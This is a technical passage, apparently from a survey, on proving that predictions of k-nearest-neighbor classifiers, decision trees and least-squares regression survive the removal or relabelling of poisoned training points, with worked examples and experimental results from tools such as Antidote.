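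The margin cannot exceed K, so large replacement budgets need a large K. Jia and colleagues use 5,000 voters for MNIST and for CIFAR10, a collection of small color photographs, and find that a larger K lowers accuracy when there is no attack. Their guarantee also covers points the attacker added or removed, so it is valid for removals alone, but often far too cautious.

### The removal test

We can test whether a prediction survives m removals by taking the K + m training points nearest to the input, deleting m that carry the winning label, and counting the labels of the remaining K. If the winning label still leads, no removal of m points can change the prediction. If another label now leads, removing the m deleted points changes the prediction.

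To see that this is exact, suppose we remove at most m points from anywhere in T, and the farthest of the K new voters is at place K + i in the original order. Then exactly i of the removed points are closer to the input than that voter, so i is at most m. Removing those i points together with the ones at places K + i + 1 to K + m leaves the same voters. So every vote that m or fewer removals can produce also results from removing exactly m of the nearest K + m points.

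Among those deletions, only the number taken from each label matters. For K = 5 and m = 10 there are 3,003 ways to choose the points, but points with the same label are interchangeable, and nothing hurts the winner more than losing m votes of its own. Let $c_a(j)$ be the number of points with label a among the nearest j. If a tie counts as a change, the prediction a survives m removals exactly when

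$$c_a(K+m)-m>c_b(K+m)\quad\text{for every other label } b$$

If a wins ties, "greater than or equal to" replaces "greater than". Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella (2025) also give an exact method in *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors*, but for changes to the input rather than to the training set.

Li and colleagues, who use this test in their tool, prove that it is monotone, meaning that if m removals can change the vote, so can any larger number. This follows from the inequality, because raising m by one adds one more point to the count and deletes one more vote for the winner. The winner's lead over label b shrinks by two if the new point has label b, shrinks by one if it has a third label, and stays the same if it has the winning label. Since the lead never grows, binary search over m finds the stability.

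For example, let K = 3 and let the labels, from the nearest point outward, be star, star, triangle, star, triangle.

| Removals m | Nearest K + m points | After deleting m stars | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 stars, 1 triangle | 2 stars, 1 triangle | star |
| 1 | 3 stars, 1 triangle | 2 stars, 1 triangle | star |
| 2 | 3 stars, 2 triangles | 1 star, 2 triangles | triangle |

Removing one point cannot change the prediction, because the next-nearest point is another star. Removing two can, so the stability is 2. The margin is 1, however, so replacing a single point is enough to change the prediction, for example by turning one of the two nearest stars into a triangle.

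With two labels and an odd K, the losing label wins once (K + 1)/2 of its points are among the nearest K + m. If the last of these points is at place p in the list, the stability is p − K. Here K = 3 and the second triangle is at place 5, so the stability is 5 − 3 = 2.

With more than two labels, the runner-up in the original vote may not be the first to catch up. Suppose K = 5 and the list starts with four circles and a square, followed by three triangles. The square's label is second, with one vote. Removing two circles brings two triangles into the vote, which leaves two circles, one square and two triangles. If a tie counts as a change, comparing the circles with the runner-up alone would wrongly prove the prediction robust at k = 2. For replacements, only the runner-up matters, because the attacker can supply any label.

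Removals can be much less effective than replacements. With K = 1, one replacement is always enough, because a new point placed on top of the input decides the vote. But if the 40 nearest points are all sevens and the next is a one, it takes 40 removals to change the answer. Gao and colleagues tested both kinds of tampering, along with additions, on MNIST's 10,000 test images, with all 60,000 training images in the classifier. On average, changing a prediction took many more removals than replacements or additions. A user who suspects that somebody added points to T needs the removal figure.

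### Conditions for the test

The argument requires that the order of training points by distance stay the same whichever points are missing. Many implementations break ties at random, so chance would affect which points vote. Jia and colleagues instead break ties by ranking the training points by a hash, a number computed from each point's own features and label, so a poisoned point cannot change the order of two clean ones.

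Preparing the data can also break the condition. Features are often divided by their standard deviation in the training set, so each removal slightly changes all the distances. The scaling must be set without using the training set, or the proof must account for it. Jia and colleagues guaranteed higher accuracy on CIFAR10 under attack when they measured distances between features from CLIP, a network pre-trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, but that guarantee similarly assumes that nobody poisoned CLIP's training data.

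A user may trust some of the training points, such as those collected in-house. Fan and Koutris (2022), in *Certifiable Robustness for Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, give an exact test that removes only untrusted points. For each rival label, the test starts with the K nearest points and adds the others one at a time, in order of distance. Each time it adds a point, it removes one untrusted point from the vote. It removes one with the winning label if it can, otherwise one with a third label, and one with the rival label only if there are no other untrusted points to remove. The prediction is not robust if the rival label ties the winning label within the removal budget.

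Sorting the n points takes on the order of n log n steps, and the rest takes time proportional to n times the number of labels, regardless of K and the budget. The printed pseudocode's stated output is whether the prediction is robust, but it returns "true" when a rival catches up, so an implementation has to swap the two answers.

### When one removal depends on another

Fan and Koutris mainly study training data whose records contradict each other. A database may require records with the same value of feature A to have the same value of feature B. For example, records with the same customer number must have the same address. If some records break the rule, nobody knows which of them are wrong. A repair is a subset of the records that obeys every rule but would break one if any other record were added. A prediction is robust in this setting if every repair leads to the same label.

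In one of their examples, six records have the labels 0, 2, 0, 0, 2 and 1 in order of distance from the input, and K is 3. The first record conflicts with the third, and the second with the sixth. Each repair removes two records, one from each pair, so there are four repairs, and label 0 wins by two votes to one in all of them. Yet the removal test shows that two unrestricted removals can change the answer, since removing the first and third records leaves 2, 0 and 2 as the nearest labels. No repair removes both, because they conflict only with each other, so one of them always stays.

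Fan and Koutris prove that the question can be answered in polynomial time if, for any two rules, one rule's starting features include all of the other's, or if the rules can be rewritten in that form. The rules "A and B together determine C" and "B determines D" meet this condition. Otherwise, as with "A determines C" and "B determines C", the question is coNP-complete even for K = 1, which means that it is as hard as any problem in coNP.

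In the easy cases, the shared features split the data into groups that do not constrain one another, so a computer can find the best result for the rival label in each group and combine the results. For a hard case, suppose each record pairs an employee with a desk, and the rules allow one desk per employee and one employee per desk. A nearby record with the winning label can be absent from a repair only if a conflicting record is present. That conflicting record also excludes others, which may include records needed for the rival label to win. The ordinary removal problem is easy because removing one point never forces another to stay.

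The simplest easy case is a training set in which some points have several possible versions, only one of them correct, for instance because a missing value has several candidates. *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* (Karlaš, Li and colleagues, 2020) showed that a nearest-neighbor prediction can be checked over exponentially many such datasets in linear or polynomial time. If there are two labels and all versions of a point share the same one, it is enough to check the dataset least favorable to the predicted label. That dataset uses the version farthest from the test point for each point with the predicted label, and the nearest version for each point with the other label. Fan and Koutris later found a linear-time method that also works for more than two labels and for points whose versions have different labels.

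### Several predictions at once

Counting labels gives an exact answer for one prediction at a time, but as with Naive Bayes, the problem becomes hard when a single attack must change several predictions. Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2022), in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, study an attacker who adds points with a chosen label so that the classifier gives that label to as many inputs from a list as possible. They prove that finding the best attack is NP-hard, even if K is 1 and the attacker may add only one point.

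With K = 1, each input on the list is the center of a ball that extends to its nearest training point. A new point inside the ball becomes the input's nearest neighbor and decides its label. To change the label of one input, the attacker can put the new point on top of it. For many inputs, the attacker needs a place where as many balls as possible overlap, and Vartanian and colleagues encode a graph in the arrangement of the balls. Their construction uses one feature per vertex, so it proves the problem hard only when the number of features can grow, as with linear classifiers.

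Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues, in *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning*, consider an attacker who flips a limited number of labels to spoil as many predictions on the training points as possible. Their algorithm comes within εn predictions of the best attack on average, where ε is a chosen tolerance. Its running time is

$$n\cdot 2^{2^{O(d+K/\varepsilon)}}$$

This is linear in the number of training points, but the upper exponent grows in proportion to the number of features, so the guarantee has little practical use with more than a few features.

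For the radius-neighbor rule, Jia and colleagues bounded the joint damage an attacker can do to several predictions. If the inputs have different predicted labels, removing one training point can take a vote for the predicted label from only one of them, so the attacker has to divide the removals among them. On MNIST, with 1,000 poisoned examples, this bound improved the accuracy they could guarantee by 15.1%. The argument fails for K nearest neighbors because one added point can displace an existing neighbor from several neighborhoods at once.

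### When the data choose K

Cross-validation, the usual way to tune K on the training set, splits T at random into groups, often ten, and predicts the labels in each group from the points in all the others. It repeats this for every candidate K and keeps the K with the lowest average error. Li and colleagues note that this may take 30 minutes on MNIST, compared with less than a minute for a prediction.

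Each training point is now a test case in its own group and may vote on test cases in the other groups, so removing a point far from the input can change the choice of K. Two points with the same label are no longer interchangeable, because they affect different test cases. A counterexample may have to combine removals near the input with removals elsewhere that change which K is best, so several sums may again have to cross their thresholds at the same time.

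The guarantee from Jia and colleagues assumes a fixed K, so it does not cover classifiers that tune K. *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2022) covers the tuning, but its method can only prove robustness, not find counterexamples. The same researchers' 2023 tool does both, in three steps.

The method first applies the removal test at the full budget k to every candidate K. If the same label survives for all of them, the prediction is robust whichever K cross-validation would choose. This step doesn't run cross-validation and often takes less than a second, even on large datasets. It can miss some robust predictions, because the test may fail only for values of K that cross-validation would never choose.

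If the first step is inconclusive, the tool narrows the search. For each candidate K, binary search finds the smallest number r of removals near the input that would change the vote. If r exceeds k, that K cannot lead to a counterexample. Otherwise, the tool keeps only removal sets that include at least r of the nearest K + k points. This narrowing does not help if some candidate K already gives a different label on the full training set, because r is then zero. This is the case when removing a distant point changes the prediction only by changing K. Li and colleagues report that r was never zero in their experiments.

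Finally, the tool tries the remaining removal sets one by one. To avoid repeating the whole cross-validation for each set, it runs cross-validation once on T and records which points it misclassifies with each candidate K. For each removal set, it rechecks only the points that have a removed point among their possible voters and whose predictions fail the quick test. If none of the sets is a counterexample, the prediction is robust.

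The remaining points stay in their original groups. The verdict therefore does not cover retraining on the clean data with a new random split, which might lead cross-validation to choose a different K.

Li and colleagues compared the tool with retraining on every possible training set. They used two datasets, Iris (135 training flowers and 15 test flowers) and Digits (1,617 training images and 180 test images), and inserted up to k altered examples into the training data. They allowed two hours per input for retraining and half an hour for the tool.

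| Dataset and budget | Possible training sets, roughly | Enumeration: verdicts and average time per input | Three-step tool: verdicts and average time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, k = 1 | 140 | 15 robust; 49 s | 15 robust; 1 s |
| Iris, k = 2 | 9,000 | 14 robust, 1 fragile; 3,086 s | 14 robust, 1 fragile; 5 s |
| Iris, k = 3 | 400,000 | 1 fragile, 14 undecided; 6,721 s | 13 robust, 1 fragile, 1 undecided; 120 s |
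| Digits, k = 1 | 1,600 | 1 fragile, 179 undecided; 7,168 s | 179 robust, 1 fragile; 3 s |

Where enumeration finished, the two agreed on every count. The proof-only method from 2022 took about a second per input, but it left two of the 15 Iris flowers undecided at k = 2 and eight of the 180 images undecided on Digits. The bound from Jia and colleagues, which also allows for replacements, proved 170 of the Digits predictions robust but none of the Iris predictions. On larger datasets, the three-step tool also decided nearly all inputs at budgets of up to 190 points.

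Enumeration failed on Digits even with a budget of one removal, which leaves only about 1,600 training sets to check. Each retraining took more than four seconds because cross-validation had to try about 160 values of K. When a learner tunes its settings, slow retraining can make enumeration impractical even if there are few training sets.

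## Decision trees: following one path with ranges of counts

A decision tree also predicts by a vote. It sorts inputs into leaves using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a feature is at most 10, and gives each input the most common label among the training points in its leaf. If the questions were fixed, a label that leads by m votes would survive any m − 1 removals, as with radius neighbors. But the learner picks the questions using the training set, so removing a point far from the input can change which points vote.

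### Growing a tree greedily

Learning the best possible tree from random examples is itself NP-hard, as theorists have long known, and *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) extends this result to learners that can also query the labels of inputs they choose. Practical learners are therefore greedy. They pick the best single question for the data at hand, split the data by the answer, and repeat on each part without revising earlier choices.

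Each question is called a split. For a numerical feature, it compares the feature with a threshold, often halfway between two neighboring values in the data. To rank the candidates, many learners use Gini impurity. If $p_i$ is the share of points in a set S that have label i, the impurity of S is

$$G(S)=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

This is the probability that two random draws from S, with replacement, have different labels. It is zero when all the points have the same label. A split φ divides a set S into $S_{\text{yes}}$ and $S_{\text{no}}$, and its score is

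$$\text{score}(S,\varphi)=|S_{\text{yes}}|\,G(S_{\text{yes}})+|S_{\text{no}}|\,G(S_{\text{no}})$$

The learner chooses the split with the lowest score. With two labels, a side with w white and b black points adds 2wb/(w + b) to the score. In the thirteen-point example, splitting at 10 leaves seven white and two black points on the left and four black points on the right, so the score is 28/9, or about 3.11. Splitting at 11 gives 4.2. (Drews and colleagues print 3.2 for this split, but their formula gives 4.2.)

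The learner then treats each side as a new training set. It stops when the points on a side all have the same label, when no split divides them, or when the tree reaches its maximum depth, the largest number of questions allowed on any path. Some learners use entropy instead of Gini impurity but otherwise follow the same procedure.

Decision trees have a reputation for being unstable because a different first split can change everything below it, but two properties make their predictions easier to check. First, a split's score depends only on how many points of each label are on each side, so it doesn't matter which point with a given label is removed from a side. Second, an input follows a single path through the tree, so the other branches don't affect its prediction. Drews and colleagues rewrite the learner so that it grows only this path. At each step, it picks the best split and continues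 with only the points on the input's side.

### Training on all possible sets at once

Their tool, Antidote, runs this learner on all possible training sets at once. It uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that runs a program on a compact description of many inputs instead of on each input separately.

The description is a pair ⟨S, r⟩, which stands for every set that results from removing at most r points from S. Antidote starts with ⟨T, k⟩, which describes the possible training sets exactly.

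For each candidate split, Antidote then calculates a range of scores. Suppose one side of the split has N points, c of which have a certain label, and r is less than N. The label's share p of that side after the removals satisfies

$$\frac{\max(0,\,c-r)}{N-r}\;\le\;p\;\le\;\frac{\min(c,\,N-r)}{N-r}$$

A label's share is lowest if all r removed points have that label, or if every point with the label is removed when there are fewer than r. It is highest if the removed points have other labels. The side has between N − r and N points left. Antidote uses these ranges instead of exact numbers in the score formula and calculates the lowest and highest result of each multiplication and addition.

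Antidote next discards splits that cannot be the best one. It finds the highest possible score of each split and calls the smallest of these u. It then keeps every split whose lowest possible score is at most u. This never discards a split that is best on some possible training set. The best split has the lowest score on that set, so it scores no higher there than the split that determined u, whose score is at most u.

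Under the rule, u must come from a split that has points on both sides in every possible training set. If no such split exists, Antidote keeps every split that divides at least one of the sets, along with the possibility that the learner stops.

For each split it keeps, Antidote takes the points on the input's side. The budget stays at r, or falls to the number of points on that side if there are fewer than r. If there are several splits, the basic version merges the resulting pairs into one. It merges ⟨S₁, r₁⟩ and ⟨S₂, r₂⟩ into the union of S₁ and S₂, with a budget of

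$$\max\bigl(|S_1\setminus S_2|+r_2,\;|S_2\setminus S_1|+r_1\bigr)$$

This is large enough to get from the union back to any set that either pair describes.

Antidote also accounts for the learner stopping early. If seven white and two black points remain with a budget of 2, the attacker may have added both black points. Removing them leaves only white points, so the learner would stop. Antidote records this case as seven white points with no budget left, and also continues with the original nine points and budget of 2.

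After the last split, it calculates the range of each label's share once more. If one label's lowest possible share exceeds the highest possible share of every other label, the prediction is robust.

### The thirteen points with a budget of two

Suppose Antidote keeps only the split at 10. The input 5 is then on the left, with seven white points and two black ones. White's share is 7/9 on the full training set. It falls to 5/7 if two white points are removed and rises to 1 if both black points are removed. Black's share is between 0 and 2/7. Since 5/7 is greater than 2/7, the prediction is white after any two removals.

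But the published formulas do not rule out the other splits. The table gives the range of scores that Antidote calculates for four of the twelve possible splits, and the scores that can really occur.

| Split | Score on all 13 points | Antidote's range | True range | Points on the input's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 4 | 6.40 | 1.33 to 13.78 | 4.00 to 6.40 | 4 white, 4 black |
| x ≤ 8 | 5.52 | 0 to 11.60 | 2.67 to 5.52 | 5 white, 2 black |
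| x ≤ 10 | 3.11 | 0 to 5.14 | 0 to 3.11 | 7 white, 2 black |
| x ≤ 11 | 4.20 | 1.25 to 6.56 | 1.75 to 4.20 | 7 white, 3 black |

The lowest upper end of the score ranges is 5.14, and all twelve ranges start below that, so Antidote keeps every split. The split at 4 puts the input among four white and four black points. Removing one white point there would give black the majority, so Antidote cannot prove the prediction robust, although retraining on all 92 possible training sets would show that it is. Antidote also keeps the split at 4 when the budget is 1.

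The ranges are too wide because each one is computed as if the attacker could use the whole budget on it. For the split at 10, the upper end of 5.14 is 9 points times an impurity of 4/7. There are 9 points only if none are removed. The impurity of 4/7 combines the highest share of white, which requires removing both black points, with the lowest, which requires removing two white points. No single training set meets all three conditions. Removing a point can never raise a score, because 2wb/(w + b) never grows when w or b shrinks, so the true upper end is the score on the full set.

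With the true ranges, only the five splits from 8 to 12 would remain, since the others cannot score as low as 3.11. In all five cases, white keeps its majority on the input's side after any two removals. A method with tighter arithmetic would therefore prove this prediction robust if it also checked the five cases separately. Merging them gives seven white and four black points with a budget of 6, which is not enough to prove the prediction robust.

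Antidote is therefore sound but not complete, since its ranges cover every possible training set but can be too wide to settle the label.

### Keeping the cases apart

Merging can undo most of the progress that a split makes. Drews and colleagues give an example with the nine points 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10, a budget of 1, the input 4, and two candidate splits, at 3 and at 4. The split at 4 puts the input with the points 0 to 4, while the split at 3 puts it with 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Each case has five points and a budget of 1, but merging them gives the original nine points with a budget of 5.

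A second version of Antidote keeps a list of separate pairs and continues with each one. It certifies the prediction as robust only if every pair leads to the same label. This version is never less precise than the merged one, but every split can lengthen the list, so time and memory grow quickly with the depth of the tree.

Even this version loses information from one step to the next. For example, the split at 11 is the best one only if some points are removed, but Antidote does not subtract those removals from the budget when it counts votes on the input's side.

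Numerical features cause another difficulty, because thresholds lie halfway between neighboring values and removing a point can create a new threshold. In the example, 3, 4 and 7 are neighboring values, so removing the 4 creates a threshold at 5. There could be about (k + 1)n thresholds per feature, so Antidote groups them into intervals, such as "somewhere between 4 and 7". An input of 5 could be on either side of such a threshold, so Antidote follows both possibilities.

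### How many predictions Antidote proved robust

Drews and colleagues tested trees of depth 1 to 4 on Iris, two tumor datasets and two versions of MNIST-1-7, one with grayscale pixels and one with only black and white pixels. The training sets ranged from 120 flowers to 13,007 digits. For each version of MNIST-1-7, they tried to prove that the predictions for 100 randomly chosen test images would survive the removal of training points.

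The experiments started with a budget of 1 and kept doubling it for the inputs that the tool could still prove robust. Each attempt was limited to an hour and 160 gigabytes of memory. An input counted as proved robust if either version of the tool succeeded.

In the headline result, Antidote took 90 seconds to prove the prediction for one image of a seven robust to 192 removals, a case with about 10⁴³² possible training sets. Most results were more modest. For trees of depth 2 on the grayscale images, Antidote proved 38 of the 100 predictions robust to 64 removals, or about 0.5% of the training set. These proofs averaged about 800 seconds each.

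The black-and-white images show the difference between the two versions. At depth 3 and a budget of 64, they performed as follows.

| Version | Predictions proved, out of 100 | Average time | Average memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 15 | 0.7 s | 150 MB |
| Separate cases | 52 | 32 s | 1,650 MB |

The version that keeps cases separate took an average of 0.3 seconds at this budget for depth 1, 0.5 for depth 2, 32 for depth 3 and 933 for depth 4. At depth 4 and a budget of 128, it always timed out, while the merged version proved one prediction robust. None of the merged version's runs timed out, and 95% finished within 20 seconds, though it attempted fewer of the difficult cases.

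Grayscale pixels were much harder, because each feature has many possible thresholds instead of one. At depth 3, the version with separate cases timed out on every grayscale image even at a budget of 0.05%, or about six points.

Whether a prediction can be proved to survive removals also depends on the class counts in the tree's leaves. On Iris, Antidote could prove this for few inputs at depth 1, because one leaf contained equal numbers of two species and a single removal could change the prediction for every input there. A second split separated the two species, which let Antidote prove it for more inputs.

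Vos, Vos and colleagues (2023) interpret these experiments pessimistically in *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning*, noting that at depth 4, a budget of four points often reduces the guaranteed accuracy to zero. But some of the predictions that were not proved robust may still be robust.

Their own approach replaces the learner with one that adds random noise to the choice of splits and labels, so that no single training point can change the probability of any resulting tree by much. This limits how far poisoning can lower the expected accuracy. But the guarantee covers average performance over the noise, so a user can't tell from it whether a particular prediction would have been the same.

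### Missing and relabelled points

Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, extended Antidote to two other kinds of tampering, in which up to m points are missing from the training set or up to l points have the wrong label. They were motivated by biased data as well as attacks. For example, a company's records may leave out some women or contain unfairly low ratings of women.

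The procedure stays largely the same, but the ranges of label shares change. For a side with N points, c of which have a certain label, the ranges are

$$\text{missing: }\left[\frac{c}{N+m},\,\frac{c+m}{N+m}\right]\qquad\text{relabelled: }\left[\frac{c-\min(l,c)}{N},\,\frac{c+\min(l,N-c)}{N}\right]$$

When points are missing, there may be infinitely many possible training sets, but the formula uses only their counts. In the thirteen-point example, white's share on the input's side of the split at 10 is between 7/11 and 9/11 if two points are missing, and between 5/9 and 1 if two have the wrong label. White's majority there would survive four removals or four additions, but only two label changes.

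A user can also combine several kinds of tampering or limit the tampering to one group. To combine them, Meyer and colleagues add points, then change labels, then remove points. They prove that this order covers every training set any other order could produce.

They tested the tool on surveys of drug use, records for predicting whether defendants will reoffend (COMPAS), census data on income, and the black-and-white digits. The version with separate cases proved that the following percentages of test predictions were robust.

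| Dataset | Training points | Depth | Tampering | 0.1% of points | 0.4% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 1,262 | 1 | Missing | 94.5 | 94.5 | 85.1 |
| | | | Relabelled | 94.5 | 92.1 | 7.1 |
| COMPAS | 4,629 | 1 | Missing | 81.9 | 45.3 | 9.2 |
| | | | Relabelled | 71.5 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Census income | 32,561 | 2 | Missing | 86.9 | 60.9 | Out of memory |
| | | | Relabelled | 72.9 | 34.8 | Out of memory |
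| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 2 | Missing | 100 | 88 | 68 |
| | | | Relabelled | 95 | 70 | 38 |

Meyer and colleagues suggest that the results depend on how cleanly the first split separates the labels. The split is least clean on COMPAS, where the tool also proved the fewest predictions robust. Limiting the tampering to one group leaves fewer possible training sets, so the tool can prove more predictions robust. When only Black defendants recorded as reoffenders could have the wrong label, the share of predictions proved robust at 0.4% tampering rose from 20.6% to 50.5%.

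Predictions from deeper trees were harder to prove robust here too. With 0.1% of the labels wrong, the share of drug use predictions proved robust fell from 94.5% at depth 1 to 83.8% at depth 2 and 8.5% at depth 3. If a split divides the data in half, all the wrong labels may fall on one side, which doubles their share there.

The computing resources needed also rose steeply with the budget. Checking one prediction on the census data took 0.6 seconds with 0.1% of the labels wrong, but 5,200 seconds and 60 gigabytes of memory with 0.6% wrong.

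### Searching for counterexamples

Meyer and colleagues tried 10,000 random relabellings of COMPAS at each of several budgets to see how many of the unproved predictions were fragile, checking 100 test predictions for changes. With up to 0.5% of the labels wrong, they found relabellings that changed four of the 100. Antidote's extension had proved 9.3% of all test predictions robust at that budget, which leaves about 87% undecided. With up to 3% wrong, they found relabellings that changed 32, and about 68% remained undecided.

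The results of both methods differed by group. With 0.4% of the labels wrong, the tool proved robustness for 50.4% of White women but for no Black defendants. This gap seems to come at least partly from the data, rather than from wide ranges alone, because the random search also found counterexamples more often for Black defendants. With 3% of the labels wrong, it found them for 50% of Black women and 37% of Black men, compared with 29% of White women and 27% of White men.

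Random relabelling is a weak way to search because it doesn't use the structure of the tree. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) presents an attack that uses that structure. It relabels one point at a time, choosing the point that lowers the model's accuracy the most.

Testing every point would normally require growing a new tree for each. But for any split, there are only four kinds of relabelling, because the point is on the left or the right and has one of two labels. The attack uses the counts to calculate how each kind would affect the score, so it can identify in advance which points would leave the best split unchanged. It then regrows only the part of the tree below the first split that changes.

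Calzavara and colleagues tested this on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. On a dataset of spam emails, the attack took about three hours to choose 10% of the training labels with the shortcut and almost seven without it.

The attack gives only upper bounds on stability, because the best point to relabel now may not belong to the best group. On one of the four datasets tested, a faster variant that relabeled the first harmful point it found did more damage than the full attack. The attack also targets overall accuracy, so a user who wants a counterexample for one prediction would have to change its objective.

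Identifying splits that cannot change also helps when people ask for their data to be deleted from a trained model. *FUTURE* (2025), a paper on such deletions, describes earlier work by Schelter and colleagues that identifies which splits in a forest stay the same when a limited number of points are removed. This makes it possible to delete those points from the model quickly, without retraining it from scratch.

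### Whether an exact method can be fast

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published proof that the exact question is hard for greedy trees, and no published polynomial-time method for answering it. The exact method that Sosnin and colleagues published in February 2026 is for models trained by gradient descent, so it does not cover decision trees.

The known hardness results apply when the learner may choose any tree. *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers* (2025) studies how hard it is to find a small tree when a few training points may count as outliers. A greedy learner trains in polynomial time, so the hardness of finding the best tree does not imply that checking the greedy learner's predictions is hard.

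The problem is easy when there are few kinds of training points. Points with the same features and label are interchangeable, so a computer can simply try every combination of how many of each kind to remove. With three yes-or-no features and two labels, there are 16 kinds. At k = 5, this leaves at most 20,349 combinations, regardless of the depth of the tree or the number of training points. But each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of kinds, so this method is impractical for images with 784 pixels.

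A tree with a single split on one numerical feature can also be checked in polynomial time if there are two labels, white and black, and a fixed list of thresholds. We first guess which split the learner will choose and how many white and black points are removed from each side of it. This guess determines the split's score and the resulting prediction. If the prediction differs from the original one, we go through the points from left to right, tracking the possible combinations of white and black points removed so far. At every other threshold, these counts determine the score, so we drop any combination that would make that threshold better than the chosen split. If some combination reaches the end with the guessed counts, the corresponding removal changes the prediction. Trying all the guesses takes on the order of n²k⁶ steps.

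This does not extend easily to many features, because each feature orders the points differently and a single pass can't track all the scores. A counterexample has to make one split at least as good as all competing splits at once, and removing a point may weaken one competitor but strengthen another. The same kind of conflict makes the problem with two sums NP-complete, but proving hardness for greedy trees would still require encoding a known hard problem in their split scores.

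A theorem in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) offers another way to prove robustness for trees that are optimal instead of greedy. These trees minimize an objective equal to the share of training errors plus a penalty for size. After any k removals, the new optimal tree has an objective on the full training set within 2k/n of the best. If all trees within this margin give an input the same label, its prediction is robust at budget k. For 1,000 points and k = 10, the check has to include every tree whose objective is within 0.02 of the best. This method is sound but incomplete, because a tree within the margin that gives a different label may never be optimal, whichever k points are removed.

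## Least squares: sorting with one covariate, search with several

Ordinary least squares fits a linear formula to numerical data. Each training point i has d covariates, $X_{i1},\dots,X_{id}$, and a label $y_i$, which is now a number such as an income. The method chooses the coefficients β that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-\langle X_i,\beta\rangle\bigr)^2,\qquad \langle X_i,\beta\rangle=X_{i1}\beta_1+\dots+X_{id}\beta_d$$

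If the formula includes a constant, it counts as a covariate that equals 1 for every point. The usual question is whether removing k points can change the sign of one coefficient, such as the estimated effect of a drug or a policy. Reaching zero counts as a change. The same question applies to predictions, because the prediction for an input x is ⟨x, β⟩. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) treats both as the problem of how far k removals can move β in a chosen direction.

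### Wrong labels

If the covariates are correct and only labels may be wrong, sorting gives an exact answer for any number of covariates. Let X be the table of covariates, with one row per point, and y the list of labels. The best coefficients are $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, so the prediction for an input x is a weighted sum of the labels:

$$\langle x,\beta\rangle=\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,y_i,\qquad z=x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$$

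The weights $z_i$ depend on the covariates but not on the labels, so changing one label doesn't affect what the other points contribute to the prediction. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, use this to find the exact range of a prediction. For each point, they multiply the weight by the largest error its label may contain in the direction that raises the prediction, with trusted labels counting as zero. Adding the k largest results to the original prediction gives the highest possible prediction, and repeating the calculation with errors that lower the prediction gives the lowest.

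For example, a least-squares line through the origin, fitted to three points with x = 1, 2 and 3 and labels 2, 3 and 2, has slope 14/14 = 1. This is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², so the labels have weights 1/14, 2/14 and 3/14. If one label may be off by up to 1, the slope is between 11/14 and 17/14, and changing the label at x = 3 gives both extremes. If two labels may each be off by up to 1, the slope is between 9/14 and 19/14.

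Meyer and colleagues also used least squares as a classifier, with labels of −1 and +1, and took the sign of the prediction as the class. The table shows the percentage of test predictions that no relabelling within the budget could change.

| Dataset | 0.1% of labels wrong | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage approvals | 93.9 | 79.4 | 61.3 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| Income above $50,000 | 91.1 | 67.8 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 0.7 |
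| MNIST-1-7 | 98.3 | 93.1 | 84.4 | 60.8 | 7.0 |

Because the method is exact, every prediction it doesn't prove robust is fragile. At 1%, the same researchers' tool for decision trees had proved 38% of predictions robust on a black-and-white version of the digits and left the rest undecided.

Checking 10,000 predictions on the income data took 384 seconds. A faster version, which computes a range for each coefficient once and reuses those ranges for every input, took 31 seconds. It is sound but incomplete, because there may be no single relabelling that pushes all the coefficients to their extremes at once.

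### Removing points with one covariate

Removing a point changes $X^\top X$, and with it the weights of all the remaining labels. With one covariate and no constant, sorting still works. The slope after a removal is the sum of xy over the points kept, divided by the sum of x² over the same points. It is at most t exactly when

$$\sum_{i\ \text{kept}} x_i\,(y_i-t\,x_i)\le 0$$

For a given t, each term depends only on its own point, so the worst removal takes out the largest positive terms. To check whether the slope can stop being positive, we set t = 0 and sort the products $x_iy_i$.

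In the three-point example, all the products are positive, so no removal can make the slope negative. To check whether one removal can lower it to 0.8, we compute the terms for t = 0.8, which are 1.2, 2.8 and −1.2. They add up to 2.8, so removing the middle point leaves zero and gives a slope of 0.8. The point at 3 had the most influential label, but removing it would raise the slope to 1.6.

A user may also want the lowest slope that k removals can produce. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, find it by repeated sorting. They set t to the current slope, remove the k points with the largest terms, and use the slope of the remaining points as the next t. They stop when the set of removed points no longer changes. If removing some set of k points gives a slope below t, the remaining terms have a negative sum. Removing the k largest terms leaves a sum at least as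 low, so the new slope is also below t. The procedure therefore can't stop while a better set exists.

On a million points with 100,000 removals, this took less than 200 milliseconds. Across all the sizes in that benchmark, it needed a median of three rounds and at most six.

### The influence heuristic

Economists more often use the heuristic from Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*. It gives every point a weight of 1 and computes how fast the coefficient changes as each weight starts to fall. It assumes that this rate stays constant until the weight reaches zero, and that the effects of different points add up. The method takes one fit, a quick calculation per point and a sort, and it works for many estimators besides least squares.

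For one covariate, we can compare the estimate with the exact result. Let $r_i=y_i-\beta x_i$ be the residual of point i, the part of its label that the full fit does not explain. Removing a set R lowers the slope by exactly

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in R}x_i r_i}{\sum_{i\notin R}x_i^2}$$

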